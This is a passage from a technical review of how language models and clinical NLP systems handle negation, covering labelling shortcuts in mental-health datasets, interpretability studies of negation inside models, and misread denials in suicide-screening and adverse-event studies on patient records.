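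Some of the scores on important negations come from very few examples. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 20 in the QNLI sample and 26 in the QQP sample, compared with roughly 100 each for SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. The examples with important negations might also be harder for other reasons, since the examples with and without them are not minimal pairs.

Training data can also teach a model a misleading rule about negation. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work on datasets in which annotators had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one. The annotators often did this by adding a negation, so "not" became a strong sign of contradiction. A model can score well on such data by counting "not" as the same evidence of contradiction in every sentence.

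### What mental-health datasets leave out

Labelling text by hand is slow, so some researchers use weak labels, which a program assigns by matching keywords or patterns. If the program labels every post containing "suicidal" as positive, it also labels posts such as "denies being suicidal" as positive. The keyword rule fits these labels perfectly, so a model that interpreted "denies" correctly would have a higher training loss.

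Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) took more care in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. They wrote patterns such as "can't sleep" for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and used them to find positive examples in Reddit posts, dropping any post in which a word such as "not" or "never" came before the pattern. They then trained a classifier for each symptom on top of BERT.

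On its own, this filter would have removed the negated matches from the training data. The labels would be cleaner, but a model could still fit them by matching keywords, and it might not encounter "never tired" until it was in use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added negation to the negative examples, which they made by rewriting positive ones with a hand-made list of substitutions, such as "never tired" for "tired". Their main results are for detecting depressed users, so they don't show how well the symptom classifiers handle real denials.

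Labels that describe a person cause a related problem. In the DECK interview data, a depressed person's truthful statement that they had no suicidal thoughts would still carry the label "depressed".

Other datasets label the topic of a sentence, whether or not the writer has the symptom. *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023) contains 21,580 Reddit sentences labelled for a search task. A sentence is relevant to a symptom if it is on topic and gives explicit information about the writer's own state. "I sleep well these days" meets both conditions for sleep problems. These labels suit a search engine, but a classifier trained on them would be correct by its labels when it flagged a denial. In *MATCHA*, a dataset of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their symptom classifiers on whether a post mentions a symptom. By that definition, a post that mentions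 a symptom only to deny it can count as positive.

In *ReDSM5*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) later relabelled part of DepreSym to separate the presence of a symptom from its absence. A psychologist read 1,484 Reddit posts and marked sentences that supported or contradicted any of the nine symptoms of depression in the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual. The best model in their benchmark, a fine-tuned version of the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, had a macro-F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for a fine-tuned BERT.

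In July 2026, Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar reported a much higher score on the same corpus in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*. They fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with extra pre-training on mental-health posts, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, or 0.88 by their more conservative estimate. But they had first removed all 427 annotations that marked a symptom as absent, about a fifth of the total, from both the training and the test data. Every remaining sentence expressed at least one symptom, so the model only had to identify which.

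Rizwan and colleagues warn that their score and the original 0.49 are "not directly comparable". The two studies split the data differently and worked at different levels of detail, and only one excluded the symptom-negative sentences. The exclusion was deliberate, because the classifier was the second stage of a system for analysing tweets, and an earlier filter was supposed to remove tweets without symptoms.

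In the initial version of the system, only 9% to 13% of the flagged tweets contained symptom language. The filter let almost everything through, and the classifier gave high scores to unrelated tweets, including sports banter. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the classifier's errors to training only on sentences with symptoms, and suggest adding symptom-negative examples. They raised precision to between 48% and 59% with a better filter and much stricter thresholds (for suicidal ideation, 0.915 instead of 0.15). Sports banter is not a denial of symptoms, so these errors are evidence about missing negative examples in general, but little evidence about negation in particular.

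Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*. They used the same corpus but kept the sentences marked absent, which made up 80 of the 324 test sentences. When MentalRoBERTa had only to name the symptom a sentence was about, whether or not the writer had it, its macro-F1 was 0.88. When it had to answer "no symptom" for the absent sentences, its macro-F1 fell to 0.63. In the run they report in detail, it recognised only 30% of the absent sentences and assigned a symptom to the rest.

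Both tasks used the same sentences, split and base model, so this drop is much better evidence than the gap between 0.90 and 0.49. It suggests that most of the high score in the July study came from recognising topics. The drop still doesn't measure negation alone, because a sentence can fail to show a symptom without containing a negation cue.

The shortage of negative examples was most severe for suicide. The precision and recall figures that Li and colleagues report imply these counts for three of the nine symptoms:

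| Symptom | Test sentences | Marked absent |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 35 | 1 |
| Sleep problems | 31 | 13 |
| Cognitive problems | 21 | 10 |

Li and colleagues' test for suicidal thoughts had only one absent sentence, so a program that always answered "present" would have an F1 of 0.986. Two of the encoders they fine-tuned to judge presence or absence had exactly this score, the best of any method they tested. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how these models would handle the London records, where more than half the mentions are negated.

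### Whether a model took the shortcut

A count of denials in the training data can show that a shortcut was available and that it fitted the labels well. That is enough to explain why a model misreads denials, but it does not prove that a particular model used the shortcut.

Important negations, those whose removal changes the correct answer, are fairly rare in the SST-2 film reviews, but RoBERTa must still have used most of them. Its macro-F1 on them was 0.86, whereas a sentiment model that ignored negation but was otherwise perfect would get every one wrong. RoBERTa may have needed few examples because its pre-training had already taught it something about how "not" changes a phrase.

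The size of the problem does not closely track the share of negations that a model could ignore. Hossain and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's score fell by 24% on the important negations in CommonsenseQA and by 21% on those in QQP, although 45% of the negations in CommonsenseQA were unimportant, compared with 97% in QQP.

The same data can even produce different rules in the same model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, another encoder, three times to judge whether a named symptom was present or absent in a sentence, changing only the random seed. Two of the three runs answered "present" for nearly everything. Accuracy averaged 75.5% across the three runs, compared with 75.3% for always answering "present". The third run learned to recognise some sentences in which the symptom was absent, with an F1 of roughly 0.36 for that class, judging by the reported mean and spread.

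These DeBERTa models were closer to assertion classifiers than to symptom classifiers, and a quarter of their test sentences were marked absent. That is a slightly larger share than in the i2b2 hospital notes, on which encoders learned to identify absent findings almost without error, so the share of absent examples is not the only thing that matters. Hospital notes repeat a few short cues such as "no" and "denies", whereas Reddit users can imply in many ways that they don't have a symptom. Li and colleagues also had only 1,163 training sentences.

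To test the shortcut directly, researchers could fine-tune the same encoder on two versions of one dataset, with and without correctly labelled denials, and compare the resulting models on minimal pairs. They would need several random seeds for each version, because a single run of DeBERTa could have supported either conclusion.

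## What happens to a negation inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the word "denies" by changing the model's internal numbers while it processes a text. So far they have done this mostly with generative models, which write an answer word by word, and much less with the encoders used for symptom screening.

### Swapping activations

The main method is activation patching. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes on the way to its output. The researcher runs the model on both texts of a minimal pair, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the copy moves the second output towards the first, the activation carried some of the difference between the two texts.

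Take the earlier invented classifier, which scored suicidal ideation at 3.0 when affirmed and 1.4 when denied. The researcher reruns the denial, but at layer 6 replaces the vector for "ideation" with the one from the affirmed sentence. If the score rises to 2.6, the swap has undone

(2.6 − 1.4) / (3.0 − 1.4) = 75%

of the effect of "denies", so most of that effect passes through this one vector. The shares from different swaps need not add up to 100%, because one route through the model can affect another.

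In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small, early generative model, using pairs such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They patched whole layers first, then single attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. The most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6. Switching them off made the model less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside test set. Their role in handling negation therefore seems to depend on the text.

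### Repeating the same answer

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues published a much larger study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, which cover facts, reasoning about fictional worlds, and images. Each pair has a plain question and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name another city when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?"

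The table shows how often each of the eight models repeated its original answer when that answer was correct.

| Model | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right kind, such as another city. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied. Models also tended to give one particular answer most often to negated questions of a given type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, they were more likely to repeat the original answer if it was also this most frequent one.

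Some of these failures may have little to do with negation. People rarely ask "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model might treat such a question as a mistake and answer the more common question instead. The benchmark's quality checks covered grammar and meaning but explicitly ignored whether a question sounded natural.

### The negation signal

Yoon and colleagues then traced the computation in four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using pairs in which the model had correctly changed its answer. The effect of "not" on the answer took an indirect route:

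1. In layers 8 to 11, attention carries information from "not" to the words that set the type of answer, such as "the capital of". Swapping this contribution undid 15.1% of the effect of negation.
2. In layers 22 to 25, attention carries information from those words to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Swapping this undid 21.9%. The direct route from "not" to the last token accounted for only 1.3%.
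3. At the last token, negation shifts the vector in much the same direction whatever the question. The average cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their mean was 0.853, where 1 would mean identical directions.

The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the last token's vector at the most effective layer, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal doesn't specify a new answer. It sets off three changes in later layers:

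- Some attention heads give less weight to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
- A small group of neurons raises the score of a favoured candidate, such as "Paris".

The model favours much the same candidate whichever answer it has to avoid, which explains why it has trouble when that candidate is the original answer. To check that these components mattered, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the plain question, and the original answer came back in 56.3% of cases.

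The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. In one head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. Doubling the neurons' changes and removing the contributions of selected heads stopped the repetition in 42.4% of failures. This is good evidence that a weak correction causes some of the failures, though stopping the repetition does not always produce a correct answer.

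The negation signal is less well established outside the Gemma models. Subtracting it at one chosen layer raised the share of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 and from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1. That layer was not the best one for Qwen or Llama, so their figures may understate the effect.

### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training could strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident. It starts from the model's scores for each possible next word and exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

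target = plain score + *β* × (negated score − plain score)

The multiplier *β* is the smallest value, from 1 up to a cap of 20, that puts another word ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the plain question. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7, so Madrid still leads by 1. Multiplying these changes by *β* = 8/3 gives targets of about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris, so Paris leads by 4. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's answers on plain questions.

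The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions. On new questions from that set, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The next table shows the results on the other five benchmarks, along with three alternative methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer. Unlikelihood training only penalises the original answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original.

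| Method | Answer changed | Right type of answer | Variety of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model another shortcut: giving the same few answers to most negated questions. When the original answer was also the one the model gave most often, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised it to 40.2%, so the model still repeated the original answer in most of these cases. For all other questions, the share with ALiT was 67.1%. Both ALiT figures are well below the 85.0% in the table, so the two analyses must select or weight the questions differently.

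A method like ALiT is less necessary for a symptom classifier. ALiT removes the need to choose one right answer to a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", but a denied symptom has only one correct label. Ordinary fine-tuning also already corrects confident errors more strongly, if the training data include correctly labelled denials.

### A competing mechanism

Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. Their models shifted towards the correct word after "not", but often not far enough, and the researchers suspected that some attention heads in the later layers were promoting the wrong word. To test this, they restricted heads so that a token could draw information only from itself and from the first token of the text, which carries no meaning.

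Restricting all heads from some middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, from between 45% and 58% to between 64% and 69%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. Removing part of a model should not normally make it more accurate, so the result is still strong evidence that late attention was interfering with the negation. Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible "shortcut heads" and suggest that they respond to words that often occur together. One resulting error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

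They traced the mechanism that handles negation correctly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", attention in the early layers moves information about "not" to "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase was negated. Attention around layer 14 then carries the result to the last token.

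Zhou and colleagues examined what that attention contributes by converting its output into the words it made more or less likely. The output promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A language model used as an annotator found promoted words that fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and found suppressed words related to the original concept in just over 30%. The test was generous, since one fitting word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough. But if the comparison is fair, the models mainly build a representation of "not gas" and only secondarily suppress "gas".

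In both studies, information moves from "not" to nearby words in the earlier layers, then to the last token in the middle layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, the most influential attention heads for marking negation cues and scopes are in the middle to late layers.

Their findings differ more on suppression. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes in their 256 neurons, this mainly made the original answer less likely, but it also made the alternative slightly less likely. The prompts may explain part of this, because "not a gas" leaves a small set of familiar options, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city in the world.

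Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate mechanism that overrides the negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong answer. Both explanations can be true, because the score for a word is roughly a sum of contributions from many parts of the model. The model gives a wrong answer when the contributions favouring it outweigh those against it. Zhou and colleagues reduced the contributions favouring the wrong answer, Yoon and colleagues increased those against it, and each intervention fixed only some of the errors.

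### A hypothesis about symptom words

Something similar may happen in a symptom classifier. Fine-tuning could associate "suicidal" so strongly with the positive label that the smaller effect of "denies" can't cancel it. This is a hypothesis, as neither study tested a symptom classifier. Researchers could test it by checking whether false alarms on denials are most common for the symptoms that get the highest scores when affirmed, as they should be if the hypothesis is right.

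In the October study, the link between confidence and repetition fits the idea that strong associations cause the failures, but a more direct test does not. The researchers measured how strongly the attention heads that retrieve the original answer supported it. If the idea were right, this support should have been greater in failures than in successes. It wasn't clearly greater in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B it was lower.

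There are also several reasons why the mechanism might not transfer:

- A symptom classifier outputs one probability for each symptom. It has no alternative answer to find, so half of the mechanism in the October study has no obvious counterpart.
- In a generative model, information flows only from earlier words to later ones. An encoder uses the words on both sides, so in "suicidal behavior: denied" the cue can affect the vector for "suicidal" directly.
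- Both studies used explicit grammatical negation, and neither tested "denies".
- Clinicians write denials all the time, whereas questions about what is not a capital are rare.

Model size is another limit. Yoon and colleagues traced the mechanism only in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because patching requires access to a model's internals. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, even by giving them the questions without patching.

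### Evidence from encoders

The direct evidence on encoders is older and comes mostly from non-clinical text. Researchers commonly use probing, in which they freeze a model and train a small classifier on its vectors to see what information they contain. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained probes to predict from the vector of a random word whether "not" appeared elsewhere in its sentence. With BERT and RoBERTa, the probes were right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

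At the same distance from "not", words inside its scope gave better predictions than words outside it, by about 3 percentage points. For RoBERTa-large, control probes for ordinary words such as "house" and "often" were about as accurate, and three of the four control words showed a larger gap between the inside and outside of their clause than "not" did. Kletz and colleagues conclude that the encoders may represent clause boundaries rather than the scope of negation. The encoders' vectors contain information about negation, but no more than about other words.

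*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that in translation encoders, lower layers were better for identifying the negation cue and upper layers for identifying its scope. This fits the early-to-late route in the generative models.

Fine-tuning can strengthen an encoder's use of the negation cue if the task requires it. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, looked for attention heads in which words inside a negation's scope gave their highest weight to the cue. They treated each head as a scope detector and scored it on Sherlock Holmes stories. The best head in BERT-base had an F1 of 53.8 before fine-tuning and averaged 67.7 over ten runs after fine-tuning on negation scope.

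Their control task is more relevant to symptom classifiers. They assigned each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so the model could succeed only by memorising words, which is similar to relying on keywords. This training barely changed the best head's F1, which was 53.1 afterwards. A classifier that relies on symptom words may therefore still have heads that connect a symptom to its negation cue. Merchant and Rahimtoroghi (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, similarly concluded that fine-tuning does not make BERT lose its linguistic information wholesale.

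However, attention to a cue doesn't mean that the cue affects the output. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that 8% of heads attended noticeably to the negation. In all of these heads, that attention correlated at most very weakly with the model's score.

There is even less evidence from medical text. *ClinicalBERT* (2019), an encoder trained to predict hospital readmission from clinical notes, has an attention head that focuses on "chronic" and "acute" whichever word it is processing. Its developers compare this to a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. The strong-word hypothesis would predict this behavior, but the head is one of 144, and the example sentence contains no negation.

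Attribution methods estimate how much each token contributes to an output. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) applied one to CheXagent, a model that matches chest X-rays with text, using a prompt that negated pleural effusion. The negation token's relative weight rose from 0.107 to 0.127 after training on pairs with opposite meanings, but this is a small change measured on a single prompt.

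None of these studies examines how a fine-tuned symptom classifier processes a denial. *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned BERT labelled both symptoms in "no chest pain or dyspnea" as adverse events, but does not trace the cause inside the model.

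## Errors on real patient records

The fine-tuned BERT that labeled "no chest pain or dyspnea" as two adverse events was processing real documents. *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* used 286 safety reports from six ongoing cancer trials. Each was a narrative of about 37 words, written by a nurse or physician after a participant fell ill. A dictionary program first identified the diseases, signs and symptoms in each report. The researchers then marked one finding at a time and trained BERT to classify whether it was an adverse event.

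Of the 995 findings, 336 were not adverse events. BERT's precision of 0.865 and recall of 0.897 imply that it wrongly labelled about 92 of those 336 (27%) as adverse events. Not all of these were negation errors, because findings from the patient's medical history or underlying disease also didn't count as adverse events. The researchers describe the negation errors but don't count them. In another report, BERT labelled both findings in "no pleural effusion disorder or pneumothorax" as adverse events.

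BERT also made the opposite mistake. It missed a chest infection in a report that included the phrase "not commenced chemotherapy related infection", meaning that the patient had not started chemotherapy. The researchers think BERT applied "not" to the wrong words. The model therefore seems to have responded to negation cues in some sentences and overlooked them in others.

This classifier falls between the two main types. Like an assertion classifier, it had a marker around the finding, but its only labels were "event" and "not an event", so denied findings shared a label with old and unrelated ones. It was also trained on only about 800 findings per run. Marking the finding was not enough to make BERT reliable on plain negations.

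### Screening pregnant women in Boston

The fullest account of how misread denials affect a screening programme comes from a study that used a rule-based system. In *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018) searched 20 years of records from a group of Boston-area hospitals for suicidal thoughts or behaviour during pregnancy or the 42 days after it. Diagnostic codes often miss these cases.

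The researchers started with 273,410 women who had a pregnancy-related code but no code for suicidal behaviour. From these they drew a sample of 5,282, matched by age, race and use of health care to the women who did have a code for suicidal behaviour during pregnancy. For 1,120 women in the sample, notes from the relevant period contained a suicide-related term.

The researchers ran these notes through cTAKES, an open-source program that labels each mention as affirmed or negated, past or current, and about the patient or someone else. It detects negation with NegEx, an early algorithm that uses a list of negation cues. The researchers flagged a woman if at least 25% of her suicide-related mentions were labeled affirmed, current and about her. One author then read a random sample of charts from each group.

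| Group | Women | Charts read | Confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic code for suicidal behaviour | 196 | 50 | 76% | 149 |
| No code, flagged from notes | 486 | 100 | 30% | 146 |
| No code, suicide-related term but not flagged | 634 | 100 | 1% | 6 |
| No code, no suicide-related term | 4,162 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The figure of 146 cases comes from applying the sample's 30% rate to all 486 flagged women, so the screen produced roughly 340 false alarms. Because the sample had only 100 charts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and the number of real cases could be between about 100 and 190.

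The number of missed cases is even less certain. Finding no case in 100 charts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Among the 4,162 women without a suicide-related term, a 3% rate would mean about 125 missed cases, almost as many as the screen found.

Most false alarms came from wrong labels on the mentions, mainly wrong negation labels. The hospitals' notes often used a template that puts the negation cue after a colon, as in "suicidal behavior: none" or "suicidal behavior: denied". NegEx did not recognise this pattern, so it labelled many denials as affirmed.

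The 25% threshold was supposed to compensate for the program's errors, and it can when they are occasional. If the program misread one denial in ten, a woman with many denials in her notes would rarely reach 25%. But if the program can't read a template, it misreads every copy of it, so a woman who denied suicidal behaviour at eight visits could have all eight mentions marked "affirmed".

Some false alarms did not involve negation. The program treated a suicide attempt in 1996 as current and a father's threats of suicide as the patient's own. It also flagged section titles and a plan to change a patient's medication if she developed suicidal thoughts.

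The program still did much better than a keyword search would have. A keyword search would have flagged all 1,120 women whose records contained a suicide-related term and found about 152 real cases, a precision of 14%. The program roughly doubled that precision and missed an estimated six of those cases.

These results don't give an error rate for transformers. NegEx failed because its rules did not cover the colon, whereas an encoder fine-tuned on notes from the same hospitals would have had many copies of the template to learn from. But any system that made the same mistake would do similar harm. If most patients say no when a clinician asks about suicide, a system that doesn't recognize the usual way of recording "no" will flag mostly patients who aren't suicidal.

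### Why a ranked list looks better

*Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* (Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues, 2022) reports a far better result from a simpler method. The researchers searched more than 200 million notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for phrases such as "thinking to kill herself", and ranked patients by how well their records matched. Reviewers read the records of the 200 highest-ranked patients for each outcome, and confirmed suicidal ideation in 98.5% and suicide attempts in 96.5%.

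The ranking uses term counts instead of a transformer. It joins all of a patient's notes into one document and gives each search phrase *i* in the document of patient *j* a weight:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *tf*ᵢⱼ × log(*N*/*df*ᵢ)

Here *tf* is the number of times the phrase occurs in the document, *df* is the number of patients whose records contain it, and *N* is the total number of patients. The system compares these weights with those of the search query. The formula gives "suicidal ideation" the same weight whether or not "denies" comes before it.

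Bejan and colleagues added a separate negation filter that removed patients whose mentions were all negated. It removed nobody from the top 200 for suicidal ideation and only one patient from the top 200 for suicide attempts, whom the reviewers had already judged not to be a case.

Negation mattered a great deal further down the search results. The search for suicidal ideation returned 187,047 patients, and about half of them had only negated mentions. Bejan and colleagues attribute this to routine screening, in which the answer is often no. In the search for suicide attempts, the figure was only 5%. Clinicians mostly record suicide attempts when they are treating an attempt or its risk factors.

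The reviewers read the records of 200 patients, about the top 0.1% of the ideation list. Some evidence about the rest comes from psychiatric forms with yes-or-no questions about suicide. Of the 8,792 patients on the list who had such a form, 4,308 (49%) had "no" in every field. These 8,792 patients were not a random sample, but their forms suggest that flagging everyone on the list would produce roughly one false alarm for each real case.

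Bejan and colleagues also estimated that precision would stay at 90% down to rank 930 on the list without the negation filter and rank 980 with it. This is weak evidence that negation matters little, because the estimate assumes that, for patients whose records nobody had checked, the probability of being a case falls from 1 at the top of the list to 0 at the bottom.

Ranking patients by how often their notes mention suicidal thoughts can hide negation errors. In an invented example, a patient spends two weeks in hospital after an overdose, and the notes affirm suicidal thoughts in 20 places and deny them in 40. A system that ignores negation counts 60 mentions, while a perfect one counts 20. Both correctly place the patient near the top of the list, because the patient did have suicidal thoughts, so the ranking doesn't reveal the 40 misread denials.

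Suppose a woman's records contain a single mention, "suicidal behavior: denied", from a routine prenatal visit. A system that ignores negation counts one mention instead of none, which still leaves her near the bottom of the list, where nobody checks. A classifier labeling only this note has no other mentions to rely on, so it flags her if it ignores "denied".

The two studies also defined a case differently, so the gap between 98.5% and 30% reflects more than the effect of negation. Bejan and colleagues counted any evidence of suicidal intent during a patient's life. By that definition, flagging the 1996 attempt, which counted as a false alarm in the Boston study, would have been correct.

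### Transformers on psychiatric notes

Three studies from 2024 to 2026 tested transformers on real notes about suicidality and reported fairly good overall scores, but none gives a separate error rate for denials in its main results.

*Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital Using Multi-Label Classification* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used 500 evaluation notes from a psychiatric hospital in Houston. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and two encoders with medical or mental-health pre-training as symptom classifiers that label whole notes. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.86 for suicidal ideation.

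That score is less impressive than it looks, because 294 of the 500 notes had the suicidal ideation label, so flagging every note would already give 0.74. Any false alarms were among the other 206 notes, but the researchers don't separate notes that deny suicidal ideation from notes that don't mention it. Their error analysis covers the rarer labels, such as exposure to another person's suicide, which only 22 notes recorded. The models often missed phrases such as "friend attempted suicide".

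*Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (Wiest, Verhees and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing denials. The study used 100 German admission notes from a psychiatric ward in Dresden, where clinicians must routinely assess suicidality. Most notes on patients who were not suicidal therefore probably contain a statement such as "no reason to assume suicidal ideation". The false-alarm rate is thus a rough guide to how often the models misread negation, although some notes never mention suicidal intent.

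The researchers prompted three versions of Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, without training them on the task. When asked a simple question about whether the patient was suicidal, two versions found 85% to 88% of the suicidal patients but also flagged more than a third of the others. The third flagged 1.2% of the patients who were not suicidal but found only 42.6% of those who were.

Adding three fictitious examples to the prompt raised the third version's recall to 83.0%, with false alarms on 8.2% of the other patients. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering reduced recall to 17.0%. The model and the notes were the same in both cases, so a false-alarm rate for a prompted model means little without the prompt. Llama 2 is also too old for these figures to be a good guide to current models.

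The largest of the three studies, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,828 mental-health visits by children and adolescents to emergency departments in Southern California. Llama 3.3 scored each note from −3 (suicidal or self-harming thoughts or behaviour definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). Each visit received the highest score among its notes, and a second classifier turned this score into a prediction.

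The AUC was 0.962, so a randomly chosen visit that involved suicidality or self-harm would rank above a randomly chosen visit that did not about 96% of the time. Adding structured data, such as diagnoses and answers to a suicide screening questionnaire, raised the AUC to 0.977.

Because a visit's score is the highest score among its notes, one misread denial can raise the score for the whole visit. Visits had an average of 7.5 notes each. If every note contained a denial and the model misread 5% of them independently, about a third of such visits would have at least one misread note. The high AUC suggests that serious errors were less common than this, but it can't show how many of the remaining errors involved denials.

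Edgcomb and colleagues could have directly tested how their methods handled negation, because their annotators had marked whether each relevant phrase was affirmed or negated in 724 of the visits. They used these visits to develop their methods and excluded them from the final evaluation. The main results report accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, but not by whether the patient denied suicidal thoughts.

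Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, examine individual errors, though on 200 synthetic notes written by another language model. Using the same seven-point scale, Llama 3.3 missed three of the 100 positive cases. In two of them, a young person had burned or scratched themselves but denied wanting to die. Saha and Edgcomb suggest that the model gave the denial more weight than the behaviour, despite being prompted to do the opposite. They treat this as a hypothesis because there were so few errors.

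If they are right, the model detected the denial but applied it to self-harm as well, when the patient had denied only suicidal intent. In a screening programme this error would produce a missed case, whereas a model that ignored the denial would have correctly flagged both patients.

### Errors after the model has read the denial

A system can also lose a negation that its language model has handled correctly. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a prototype diagnostic aid in which a small language model, Qwen3.5 9B, first sorts a patient's symptoms into those present and those the patient denies. A second program then matches each symptom to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormal findings. If there is no literal match, the program chooses a term with a similar vector.

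Singh tested the system on 750 published case reports and found 26 cases in which the second stage turned a denied symptom into an affirmative term:

- Denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis".
- Denied pain became "Pain insensitivity", which is an abnormality in its own right.
- "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance, a genetic disease.

In the first two examples, the item already carried the label "denied" when it reached the matching stage, so a better language model would not have prevented those errors. The 26 cases don't give an error rate because the total number of denials isn't reported. Case reports are usually more complete and better written than hospital notes, so the task may be easier here than it would be in a clinic.

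Recording a denied symptom as present is a worse error than leaving it out. For one of its scores, the system assigns each symptom +1 if it is present, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if it is not recorded, then compares these values with the pattern expected for each disease. Leaving out a denied symptom changes its value from −1 to 0, while recording it as present changes the value from −1 to +1, an error twice as large.

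The language model made a different mistake in the first stage, where it invented denials. In a report on a woman with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it listed seven symptoms as absent, but the text explicitly denied only one. The score for sarcoidosis was −0.024, which counted against the correct diagnosis. When a researcher removed the six invented denials, the score rose to 0.073.

*Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (2024) reports similar errors on adolescents' forum posts, which are not patient records. A GPT model inferred from the sentence "I have amazing people around me" that the writer had not lost a parent. GPT-4 also got the scope of a negation wrong. A writer mentioned that people with autism can have meltdowns and said that this had never been a problem for them personally. The model recorded that the writer did not have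 autism.

### Uncertain causes and local templates

In an error analysis, a person reads the mistakes and decides what caused them. This is fairly reliable for a rule system, because anyone can check whether the rules cover a colon, but much less reliable for a neural network. The full phrase that misled the adverse-event classifier began "admitted with" and mentioned back pain before "no chest pain or dyspnea". The researchers list "admitted to hospital with" as a typical sign of an adverse event in their reports. BERT may have ignored "no", or used it but given more weight to "admitted with". Running the sentence again, first without "no" and then without "admitted with", would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report doing this.

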